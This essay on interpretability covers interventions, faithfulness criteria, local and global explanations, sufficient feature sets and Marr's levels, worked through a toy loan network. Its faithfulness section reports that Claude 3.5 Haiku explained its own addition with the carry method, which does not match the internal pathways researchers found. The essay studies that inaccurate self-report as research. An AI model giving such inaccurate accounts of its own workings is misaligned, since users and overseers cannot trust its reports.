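# Levels of explanation for neural networks, and what makes an explanation complete and consistent

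## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose a general structure, and a training procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers until the program's outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. Neural networks translate text, score loan applications and write software. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how they do this. The explanations it produces answer questions such as "why did the network give this applicant a low score?" or "how does it add two numbers?"

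Researchers can read every number in a neural network exactly, repeat any run perfectly and change any part at will, yet this access does not by itself give them an understanding of the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts this access with the natural sciences, where instruments limit what anyone can observe. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) illustrates the gap with code. Fewer than 100 lines define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to follow those lines. After training, the network has millions of numbers, and at the time nobody could work out from them how it told a cat from a dog. Researchers have since recovered only pieces of such computations.

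### The parts of a network, and a loan rule

A lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and a clean payment record, or if somebody guarantees the loan. The rule is (A and B) or C, where A is high income, B is a clean record and C is a guarantor.

A very small network can compute it. The three facts are its inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Inputs travel along connections, and every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A unit adds up what arrives, usually together with a constant, and applies some simple function to the total; the result is the unit's activation. In the loan network one unit, h, receives A and B with weights of 1, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0:

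h = max(0, A + B − 1)

The output unit adds h and C, again with weights of 1, and the network approves the loan if this score is at least 1. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible kinds of applicant, and the network approves five of them.

| High income (A) | Clean record (B) | Guarantor (C) | h | Score (h + C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
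| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |

The person who set these weights by hand knows that h is there to detect a high income together with a clean record. Training produces the same sort of numbers, but many more of them, and with no explanation of what each unit is for. Large networks also arrange their units in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next.

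Large language models use a layered design called the transformer. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between token positions, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are banks of units much like h, process the information at a single position. All of these components share a running state called the residual stream. Heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and write their outputs back to it (*MURANO*, 2026, a paper on software for interpretability experiments).

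### What to explain, and how to test it

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum. In the stock example used by Räz (2024) in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the explanandum is that a window shattered, and the explanation is that somebody threw a rock at it. With networks, the explanandum may be one output, a pattern across many outputs, or something as general as the fact that large networks do well on data they were not trained on. It helps to settle which of these is at issue before judging an explanation, because a good explanation of one may not explain another at all.

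Activations show what happened in a run, but not which parts mattered. To find that out, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal value and observe the effect. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Setting h to 0 in the loan network changes the decision for the applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor from approved to refused, and leaves the other seven decisions unchanged.

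Whether h matters depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs the network receives and how often it receives each one. If every applicant brings a guarantor, h never changes a decision. If no applicant does, h settles every case, and "approve when income is high and the record is clean" describes the network without error. Two lenders with different applicants could therefore need different explanations of the same network.

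Researchers also move activations from one run to another, which is called activation patching. For example, h is 1 for an applicant with a high income and a clean record. Inserting that value into the run for an applicant with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor raises the score from 0 to 1, and the network approves. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns against treating patching as interchangeable with editing the weights. A patch alters one run, whereas a weight edit alters every run, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

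The technique also works on real models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They had found features for Texas inside the model, where a feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable concept. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin could not have reached that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a link too, but it also goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) singles out this experiment as a direct test of an explanation, because the intervention could have refuted the explanation's claim about the model's internal state.

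### Looking from outside and looking inside

Many methods explain a network without examining its internals. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and look for a simpler description that would have given the same answers. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, do this for a single input by building a simple model that imitates the network's outputs on similar inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, once with the explanation and once without, and each time predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A good explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

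We can write down the loan network's whole input-output table by observing its behaviour, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow over a billion different applicants, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a purely behavioural explanation has to skip parts of the input space or group cases together, and that either way it is a poor guide to inputs unlike those already tested.

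Mechanistic interpretability traces a network's internal computation component by component. Räz calls it a misconception that only engineers need this kind of explanation, and he seems right. A loan applicant wants to know why the model produced its decision, and the best answer may draw on the model's internals and include facts that testing it from the outside would never reveal.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between mechanism and behaviour misleading at best. Mechanistic work already depends on behavioural measurements, because every ablation ends by checking what the model does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues add that behaviour can narrow down the candidate mechanisms before anyone looks inside the model, especially through the unusual cases in which it fails, because different algorithms tend to fail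 on different cases.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

The approaches differ in the standard they usually aim for. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps.

An explanation can predict a neural network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about the steps that produce them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two pathways in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum as something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) lists two other methods one might guess: the model has memorised a huge table of sums, or it uses the longhand method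 that children learn at school. Both guesses also predict 95, but neither matches the pathways the researchers found. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which gives the right sum but isn't how the model computed it.

The researchers' diagram comes from a more readable model that only approximates Claude, and they treat it as a hypothesis. But they also tested it by intervening on Claude itself, which is a reason to believe it over Claude's own explanation. In a journal citation where predicting the year required the same "6 plus 9" step, they replaced the feature for that step with the one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, as the last-digit pathway would imply.

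Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness for explanations detailed enough to give values sᵢ for the activations at each layer i. Such an explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a distribution of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches the model's actual activations xᵢ for inputs from that distribution. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and an explanation can be faithful on one set of inputs but not on another. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the definition but identify a weakness in it, which is that some computations spread over several layers, so the boundaries between layers need not be the boundaries between steps. The definition also assumes that there is a single internal explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption, while Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025)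 contest it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

Even the behavioural standard is hard to measure, because two common checks can disagree. Suppose someone explains the network's approval of the applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor by saying "there is a guarantor". If we keep the guarantor and set the other facts to 0, the network still approves, which suggests that the explanation is good. If we instead remove the guarantor and keep the other facts, the network also approves, which suggests that the guarantor made no difference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these checks can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper attributes this to the requirement that an explanation "accurately reflect the model's behaviour", which leaves open which comparisons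 count. The choice matters legally because lenders in the United States must tell people the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

### A complete explanation that helps nobody

If an explanation is judged by how well it matches the model's internal steps, listing every step is an easy way to get a perfect score. For the applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, the loan network computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, keeps the 1 because it is not negative, adds 0 for the missing guarantor, and approves because 1 is at least 1.

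Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full trace of a network's computation on an input the straightforward explanation. Every network has one for every input. If f is the network, x the input and y the output, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, because each line follows from earlier lines by arithmetic. It includes every step between input and output, and no other explanation can be more accurate.

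With one hidden unit, the trace is easy to read. With a billion weights, it contains roughly a billion multiplications for a single output. A reader who checked them all would know that the arithmetic was correct, but not why the network refused the loan or which of those steps matter for the next applicant.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the trace as an explanation, but a bad one. Räz considers an even larger record, which adds the training process and the training data, and denies that it is an explanation at all because nobody can grasp it. He holds that an explanation must be both based in fact and graspable, and that these requirements conflict because making something graspable usually means leaving out or distorting some of the facts. Whether or not the trace counts as an explanation, it is completely factual but impossible to grasp.

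The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on the same problem. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might help. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, paragraph 59 of the judgment also rejects a detailed step-by-step description, which is very nearly the full trace.

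Completeness therefore cannot be the only demand, and brevity is an obvious second. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that it is reasonable to expect some description of a trained network shorter than a list of all its weights and activations, but concedes that nothing guarantees a satisfying one. A shorter description will also usually be less accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), collects other demands from the philosophy of science. An explanation must not contradict itself, and it should make predictions that could turn out false. The trace does not contradict itself, but it offers very little in the way of predictions because it describes one run that has already happened.

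If completeness is not the only goal, the same network can have many explanations, as the loan network shows. They can differ in scope: "There is a guarantor" explains one approval, while (A and B) or C covers all eight applicants. They can also differ in abstraction, as when the formula max(0, A + B − 1) and the phrase "high income and a clean record" describe the same step. Some are less precise than others. "Approve anyone with a guarantor" gets seven of the eight applicants right but fails for the one with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. The audience matters too, because an applicant with a bad record wants to hear that a guarantor would have changed the decision, while an engineer looking for a fault wants to know what h did.

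## One prediction, a class of inputs, or the whole model

The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs it covers. A local explanation covers one input and others close to it, while a global explanation covers every input the model is meant to handle.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define both with the same formulas. Let f be the network, R a region of its possible inputs, and T a simpler model that somebody offers as an explanation. L(T, f, R) measures how badly T imitates f on R, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules. T explains f on R if

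L(T, f, R) ≤ L* + ε and Ω(T) ≤ κ

where L* is the lowest error that any candidate model can reach on R, and ε and κ are limits that the researcher sets. For a global explanation, R is the whole region where the network has to work. For a local explanation of the output at x*, R is a ball of radius r around x*:

B_r(x*) = {x : d(x, x*) ≤ r}

Here d is the distance between two inputs, which in the loan network can be the number of facts on which two applicants differ. Take the applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, written (1,1,0). The rule "approve if income is high and the record is clean" is right for this applicant and for the three who differ in one fact, so it is a perfect local explanation at radius 1. It is right for five of the seven applicants within radius 2, and for five of the eight within radius 3, which includes all applicants. A local explanation therefore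 needs to state its radius.

The definition only requires T to come close to the best candidate. If all the candidates imitate the network badly, a bad imitation still meets the definition, so it is worth asking for T's error as well.

Fossemò and colleagues applied the scheme to taste in food. They surveyed 54 people about recipes from an Italian cooking site, derived 210 recipe comparisons per person, and trained neural networks to predict which recipe a person would prefer. A program that learns logical rules then imitated the networks, as a whole and around single comparisons. Its rules assign penalties to features of a recipe and predict that the person will prefer the recipe with the lower total penalty.

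### LIME and what followed

The idea of a simple model that only has to hold nearby became popular with Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. For an input x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where π_x defines the neighbourhood of x. In practice, LIME makes many randomly altered copies of x, runs the network on each, and counts the copies closer to x more heavily. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs on these copies. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. The same procedure works on any classifier.

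In the loan network, correctly calculated linear fits can give the guarantor very different weights, depending on the neighbourhood. Suppose the copies of (1,1,0) are the four applicants within distance 1, all counted equally, and that 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal. The linear model that fits them is A + B − 1, which gives the guarantor no weight. If the copies are instead all eight applicants, the best linear fit is A/4 + B/4 + 3C/4, and the guarantor counts three times as much as either of the other facts.

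Every applicant within distance 1 of (1,1,1), the applicant with all three advantages, also gets approved, so the fitted model is the constant 1 and every weight is zero. No single change would alter the decision. Two changes together would, but a narrow linear fit cannot represent that.

Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to help people judge a whole model, so they developed an extension, SP-LIME, that shows a few well-chosen local explanations. It selects the set with the greatest coverage, meaning the total importance of the features that appear in it. A second explanation built on the same features as the first adds no coverage, so SP-LIME tends to select explanations that add new features. For the loan network, one explanation about a guarantor and one about income and record would be enough. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* that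 SP-LIME does not report which inputs, or how many, each chosen explanation fits best.

Some later researchers replaced LIME's linear model. LIME's inventors turned to rules in 2018 with anchors, which are sets of features that, when fixed, make the prediction unlikely to change. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) singles out anchors for their conceptual clarity. Other researchers looked for better ways to get from single predictions to the whole model, a step also faced by those who trace internal mechanisms one input at a time.

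### Classes and subpopulations

Some explanations cover a group of inputs, which is more than one prediction but less than the whole model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) treats explanations of one output class as a separate category. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, such an explanation might identify the concepts, such as the film's genre, that account for the "positive" verdicts. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls explanations of what a class of images has in common "semi-local". A doctor who wants to know why a model gave one patient a particular diagnosis needs a local explanation instead.

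A class-level explanation of the loan network's refusals is "no guarantor, and either a low income or a bad record". Because the network has only two outputs, this also determines which applicants it approves, so it is a global explanation too. In a classifier with a thousand categories, fully explaining one category would not explain how the network tells the other 999 apart. A class-level explanation can also be true without being enough. For example, no refused applicant has a guarantor, but the network approves (1,1,0), who doesn't have one either.

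Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, built a system in which the user moves between scopes by asking questions. Their model consists of two learned rules for when one living thing tracks down another: a carnivore tracks down a herbivore, and a herbivore tracks down a plant. A user who asks what "tracks down" means gets these rules, and a user who asks about a particular case gets the relevant rule with names filled in: Bella tracks down Bobby because Bella is a carnivore and Bobby is a herbivore. The user can then ask about the concepts in that answer, such as why Bobby is a herbivore, and continue until the system reaches a plain fact, for which it can show a picture. Finzel and colleagues call the two rules a global explanation, though in the terms used here they are class-level.

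The dialogue is based on a tree in which each statement's children are the statements it follows from. The user moves down the tree by asking for the reasons for a statement, and can move back up. In the loan case, the user might move from the approval rule to "income is high and the record is clean", and from there to the payments that make the record clean.

This is easier for the system than it would be for a neural network, because its model is a set of logical rules and the tree is the model's own proof, so the explanations must match what the model does. A neural network supplies no such proof, so someone would have to establish the class rule, its application to the case and the meaning of the concepts separately. The system also explains only positive cases. It can explain why Bella tracks down Bobby, but it has no tree for why a dog does not track itself down. In lending, people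 most want explanations for refusals. Finzel and colleagues presented a proof of concept and had not yet tested it on users.

GAM, a method from Ibrahim and colleagues, groups predictions by how similar their feature scores are, instead of fixing the groups in advance. The scores come from LIME or a similar tool, applied to many single predictions. GAM first drops the signs and rescales each prediction's scores to add up to 1. It then compares predictions by how they rank the features. One of its two distance measures goes through every pair of features and, wherever two predictions rank the pair in opposite orders, adds the product of the four scores involved. Differences in the ranking of unimportant features therefore add almost nothing to the distance.

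GAM forms the groups by picking K predictions at random as centres and assigning every other prediction to the nearest centre. It then replaces each centre with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This produces K lists of feature scores, each with the inputs it fits best. The user can raise or lower K to see more or fewer subpopulations, and can choose a starting value using a standard measure of how well separated the groups are.

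Because GAM drops the signs of the attributions, it may put two applicants in the same group when whether they had a guarantor was decisive for both, even if having one pushed the first towards approval and lacking one pushed the second towards refusal.

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested GAM on artificial data with a known answer. In half the cases only the first of two features predicted the class, and in the other half only the second did. A small network reached 99% accuracy, and GAM, using LIME scores, split 2,000 test cases into groups of 953 and 1,047. At the centre of one group, the first feature had 93% of the importance, and at the centre of the other, the second feature had 95%. When the first feature was the useful one in 75% of cases, GAM put 72% of cases in the group for that feature. These results were good, but they depended on LIME. With Integrated Gradients, which compares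 the input with a neutral baseline, GAM split the evenly divided data into groups of 610 and 1,390. With DeepLIFT, which also needs a baseline, the groups and their scores varied greatly with the choice of baseline.

The real datasets are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answer. On the task of telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, GAM found three subpopulations, and about seven of its top ten features were also in the top ten for XGBoost, a different kind of model trained for the same task. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that two equally accurate models can learn different things. With DeepLIFT scores, the three subpopulations shared about eight of their top ten features with one another, which is awkward for a method meant to find differences between groups.

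On the classic iris dataset, the three subpopulations matched the three species except for one misplaced flower, so here GAM recovered class-level explanations without being set up to do so. The explanations themselves were less accurate. A simple linear classifier relied most on petal length to recognise the species setosa, but GAM gave petal length only 3% of the importance for that group.

Two user studies used applications for home credit. In the first, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network on seven useful features and three columns of random noise. They showed 55 online workers GAM's bar chart with the feature names removed and asked them to discard the three least important features. The workers discarded the noise in 94% of cases, which shows that GAM gave the noise low scores and that the workers could identify the shortest bars. In the second, 55 credit modelling practitioners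 compared GAM with SP-LIME as a guide to improving a model. Their answers divided almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference, so GAM's main addition, the subpopulations, did not lead most of them to prefer it.

### Global does not mean abstract

An explanation's scope and its level of abstraction are separate choices, even if published global explanations tend to be more abstract than local ones. Madsen and colleagues give the example "simply print all weights". The printout is global because it covers every input the network could receive, yet it is about the least abstract description possible. The loan network's weights and its constant of −1 determine all eight decisions with no reference to income or guarantors. A local explanation can be quite abstract, as in "she had somebody to vouch for her", which explains one approval.

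### Facts that settle the decision

LIME's simple models can be wrong even close to the input. A stricter approach looks for facts that guarantee the output. A set of features S is sufficient for the input x if fixing those features at their values in x settles the output, whatever the other features are:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z

The notation on the left denotes an input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Such a set is minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee.

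For (1,1,1), the loan network has two minimal sufficient sets. One is {C}, because an applicant with a guarantor is approved regardless of income or record. The other is {A, B}, because a high income and a clean record are enough without a guarantor. Each set completely justifies the approval, though the two have no facts in common. The narrow linear fit gave all three facts a weight of zero for this applicant, so it revealed neither set.

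The global version requires one set that is sufficient for every input. For the loan network, that set must be {A, B, C}, because changing any one of the three can change the decision. The network approves one input and refuses the other in each of these pairs: (1,1,0) and (0,1,0), which differ only in A; (1,1,0) and (1,0,0), which differ only in B; and (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), which differ only in C.

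Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient set of features. If each of two sets is enough to determine the output for every input, the features they share are also enough, so there can't be two different minimal sets. A feature belongs to the global set exactly when changing it alone would alter the output for at least one input. A single input, however, can have a huge number of minimal sets. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 21, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 352,716 such sets.

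The unique global set is of limited help. It lists the facts that ever matter, which in a large network may be nearly all of them, but not the rule that combines them. The set would also be {A, B, C} for a lender who approves only applicants with all three advantages.

### The cost of finding them

Smaller sets are easier to read, so the natural task is to find the smallest one. Bassan and colleagues' 2024 paper compares how hard this is across different kinds of model.

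| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which counts as feasible. No method can guarantee this for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder still. These classifications describe the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular network.

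For neural networks and decision trees, then, explaining the whole model takes less computation than explaining one prediction, because the global set is unique. We can find it by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the guarantee still holds. Any order leads to the same set. For a neural network, each check is a hard problem, but we need only one per feature, and programs for verifying networks can attempt these checks.

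With a single input, the order in which we try to remove features matters. From (1,1,1), if we try A first, we can drop A and then B, which leaves {C}. If we try C first, we can drop it, but then we can't drop A or B, so we finish with {A, B}, which is twice as large. To be sure of having the smallest set, we may have to search an exponential number of candidates.

In linear models the order of difficulty reverses, and explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model. Each feature's contribution to one output is its weight times its value, so we can pick the features with the largest contributions and stop when they determine the output. This method fails when the same set of features has to work for every input.

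A guarantee without exceptions often requires a long list of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a looser version, in which the chosen features only have to settle the output with probability at least δ. For one input x the condition is

Pr_z[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ

and the global condition takes the average of this probability over all inputs x. In other words, draw one applicant at random, then another who agrees with the first on S, and ask how often the network gives both the same decision.

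Suppose the eight kinds of applicant are equally common and S is {C}. Two applicants with guarantors always get the same decision. The network refuses three in four applicants who have no guarantor, so two applicants without guarantors get the same decision with probability 5/8. The average is 13/16, or about 0.81, so the guarantor alone is a global explanation at δ = 0.8. The set {A, B} scores only 0.625. Under the looser version, the minimal set may no longer be unique, since both {C} and {A, B} are minimal at δ = 0.6. The number of minimal global sets is also exponential in the worst case.

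For a single input, adding a true fact to an explanation can lower its score. Applicant (1,0,1) has a bad record but gets approved because of the guarantor. A random applicant gets the same decision with probability 5/8, but if we hold the bad record fixed, this falls to 1/2. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global average can never fall in this way, so if we can't remove any single feature from a global explanation, we can't remove any group of features either. For any model that runs in polynomial time and any fixed dataset, removing features one by one therefore finds a minimal global set in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method can find a minimal set for single inputs of neural networks unless P = NP.

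A minimal set need not be the smallest, as {A, B} showed. For the smallest set the 2026 paper proves an approximation: a method that keeps adding the most useful feature ends with a global set at most a constant factor larger than the best. This holds under the following conditions:

- The model is a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees.
- The inputs come from a fixed, finite dataset.
- The features are statistically independent of one another.
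- The factor depends on the curvature k, which measures how far features gain from being combined. It is of the order of 1/(1 − k) plus a logarithmic term, so it grows without limit as k approaches 1.

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any bounded approximation factor for a single input, even if the dataset contains only one example.

The independence assumption is unlikely to hold for loan data, because people with high incomes probably also have cleaner records. An applicant who has just been refused wants the reason for that refusal, and the result makes a different problem easy.

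Koriche and Bounia object to the fixed dataset. With many features, any dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and an explanation that fits the dataset may not describe what the network does on other inputs. They keep the independence assumption but let every combination of feature values occur. They also reverse the task. Given a limit of k features (k is now a number of features), they look for the set with the highest global score.

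Their method writes the network's output, coded as +1 or −1, as a sum of terms, each involving a particular set of features. The global score of a set is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve no features outside the set. The loan rule has a constant term of 1/4 and a coefficient of 3/4 for the guarantor. Their squares add up to 5/8, so the guarantor's score is again 13/16. Because large coefficients show which features work together, the method can find combinations whose members look useless separately. With high probability, the score of the set it finds is within a chosen ε of the best possible, and the running time is polynomial in the number of features for fixed k, ε and number of values per feature.

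Koriche and Bounia compared the new method with a stepwise method, which adds the best single feature at each step. In one artificial task, a decoy feature helps a little by itself, while the others help only as a complete group. The new method found the full set in all 40 runs. The stepwise method chose the decoy and then stopped in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features.

On real data, the two methods' scores differed little. For small neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the stepwise method in 211, but when the stepwise method missed the best set, its score was at most 0.018 lower. On the datasets reported in detail, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five features, while the stepwise method took a fraction of a second. The researchers also ran the new method with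 ε = 0.35, which is a weak guarantee because even an empty set cannot have an error above 0.5, although the measured errors were far closer to the best possible than the guarantee requires.

One of the datasets contains credit applications with 20 features. The three features that together best predict the network's decision are whether the applicant has a checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. Two applicants who match on all three still get different decisions about a quarter of the time.

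## Describing one network at several levels of abstraction

The lending rule and the arithmetic inside the loan network are two descriptions of the same computation. Most attempts to sort such descriptions start from three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in his 1982 book. The computational level covers what a system computes and why computing it is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system computes it, meaning the representations it uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

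*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits and carry, or binary digits, or Roman numerals. At the implementational level, it might be made of gears or silicon. A description at one level does not determine the levels below it. The loan network's eight decisions could also come from a points system that gives one point for a high income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor, and approves at two or more. A network built that way would not need a unit like h.

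### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm a small transformer uses to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP units, and about 227,000 weights in all. It scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

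At the computational level, the network computes (a + b) mod 113, and this is the appropriate thing to compute because its training examples were sums of that kind. At the algorithmic level, it could have laid the numbers along a line, like the marks on a slide rule, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Instead it places them around circles and adds angles:

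1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activations, places a at the angle wa on a circle by recording cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the circle's frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round it.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to get the sum of the two angles:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
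 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle wc:
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
 This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these values over five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, to get the score for c.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The circle for k = 14 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. If all five circles are weighted equally, the correct answer has a total score of 5 and the one that is off by 8 has about 1.4.

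At the implementational level, 433 of the 512 MLP units each mostly follow a single frequency, and 44 of those follow the frequency k = 14. Two attention heads help combine the sines and cosines, while the other two only make the embeddings larger. A chip runs all of this as matrix multiplication.

| Level | Description | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | It adds modulo 113 | What will it answer for 100 and 50? | What happens if we remove one frequency? |
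| Algorithmic | It adds angles on five circles | Why does it get pairs right that it never saw in training? | Which units should we change to remove k = 14? |
| Implementational | These units and weights, on this chip | Which units carry k = 14? | What are those units for? |

The best evidence for the algorithm comes from ablations. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores significantly increased its loss, a measure of error. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the 433 units with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

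During training, a network's internal computation can also change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. The network memorised its training pairs within the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance hardly changed, either on those pairs or on new ones. But Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies did more and more damage over this period, which showed that the circles were gradually replacing the memorised answers. The network began to answer new pairs correctly only after this period, as it lost what it had memorised, so someone who looked only at its behaviour would have dated the change thousands of passes too late.

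The cause was weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. It favours the circles because they need less weight than a memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. This history doesn't obviously belong to any of Marr's levels. Tomaso Poggio later extended the levels to include learning and evolution, as Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) mention in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*.

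Other networks solve the same task differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, that start from the same circles. In a clock network, the attention layer's output encodes the sum of the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two embeddings. In a pizza network, the output is the vector sum of the two embeddings. The two algorithms can look alike. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza outputs.

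One algorithm can also serve several tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on how the language model Llama-3.1-8B does sums with months, weekdays and times of day. For all three, the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism, which is made of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These tasks are different at the computational level, so we could not infer from the model's ability to add months that damaging this mechanism should also affect its sums with weekdays.

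### Who needs which level

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to particular people, those who lack the knowledge they need to explain it, and that different people need different knowledge. Zednik splits Marr's computational level into "what" and "why" questions, and adds "how" questions for the algorithmic level and "where" questions for the implementational level. He then considers which people in a bank would ask each question about a system that scores loan applicants for risk.

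The clerk who enters the data needs to know what the system does: which inputs it takes, in which format, and which output to pass on. The loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the system associates risk with a foreign place of birth, and an applicant needs to know which facts counted against them. Zednik treats the last three needs as "why" questions, because answering them means relating the system's values to things in the world. The engineers who repair or improve the system mostly ask "how" and "where" questions.

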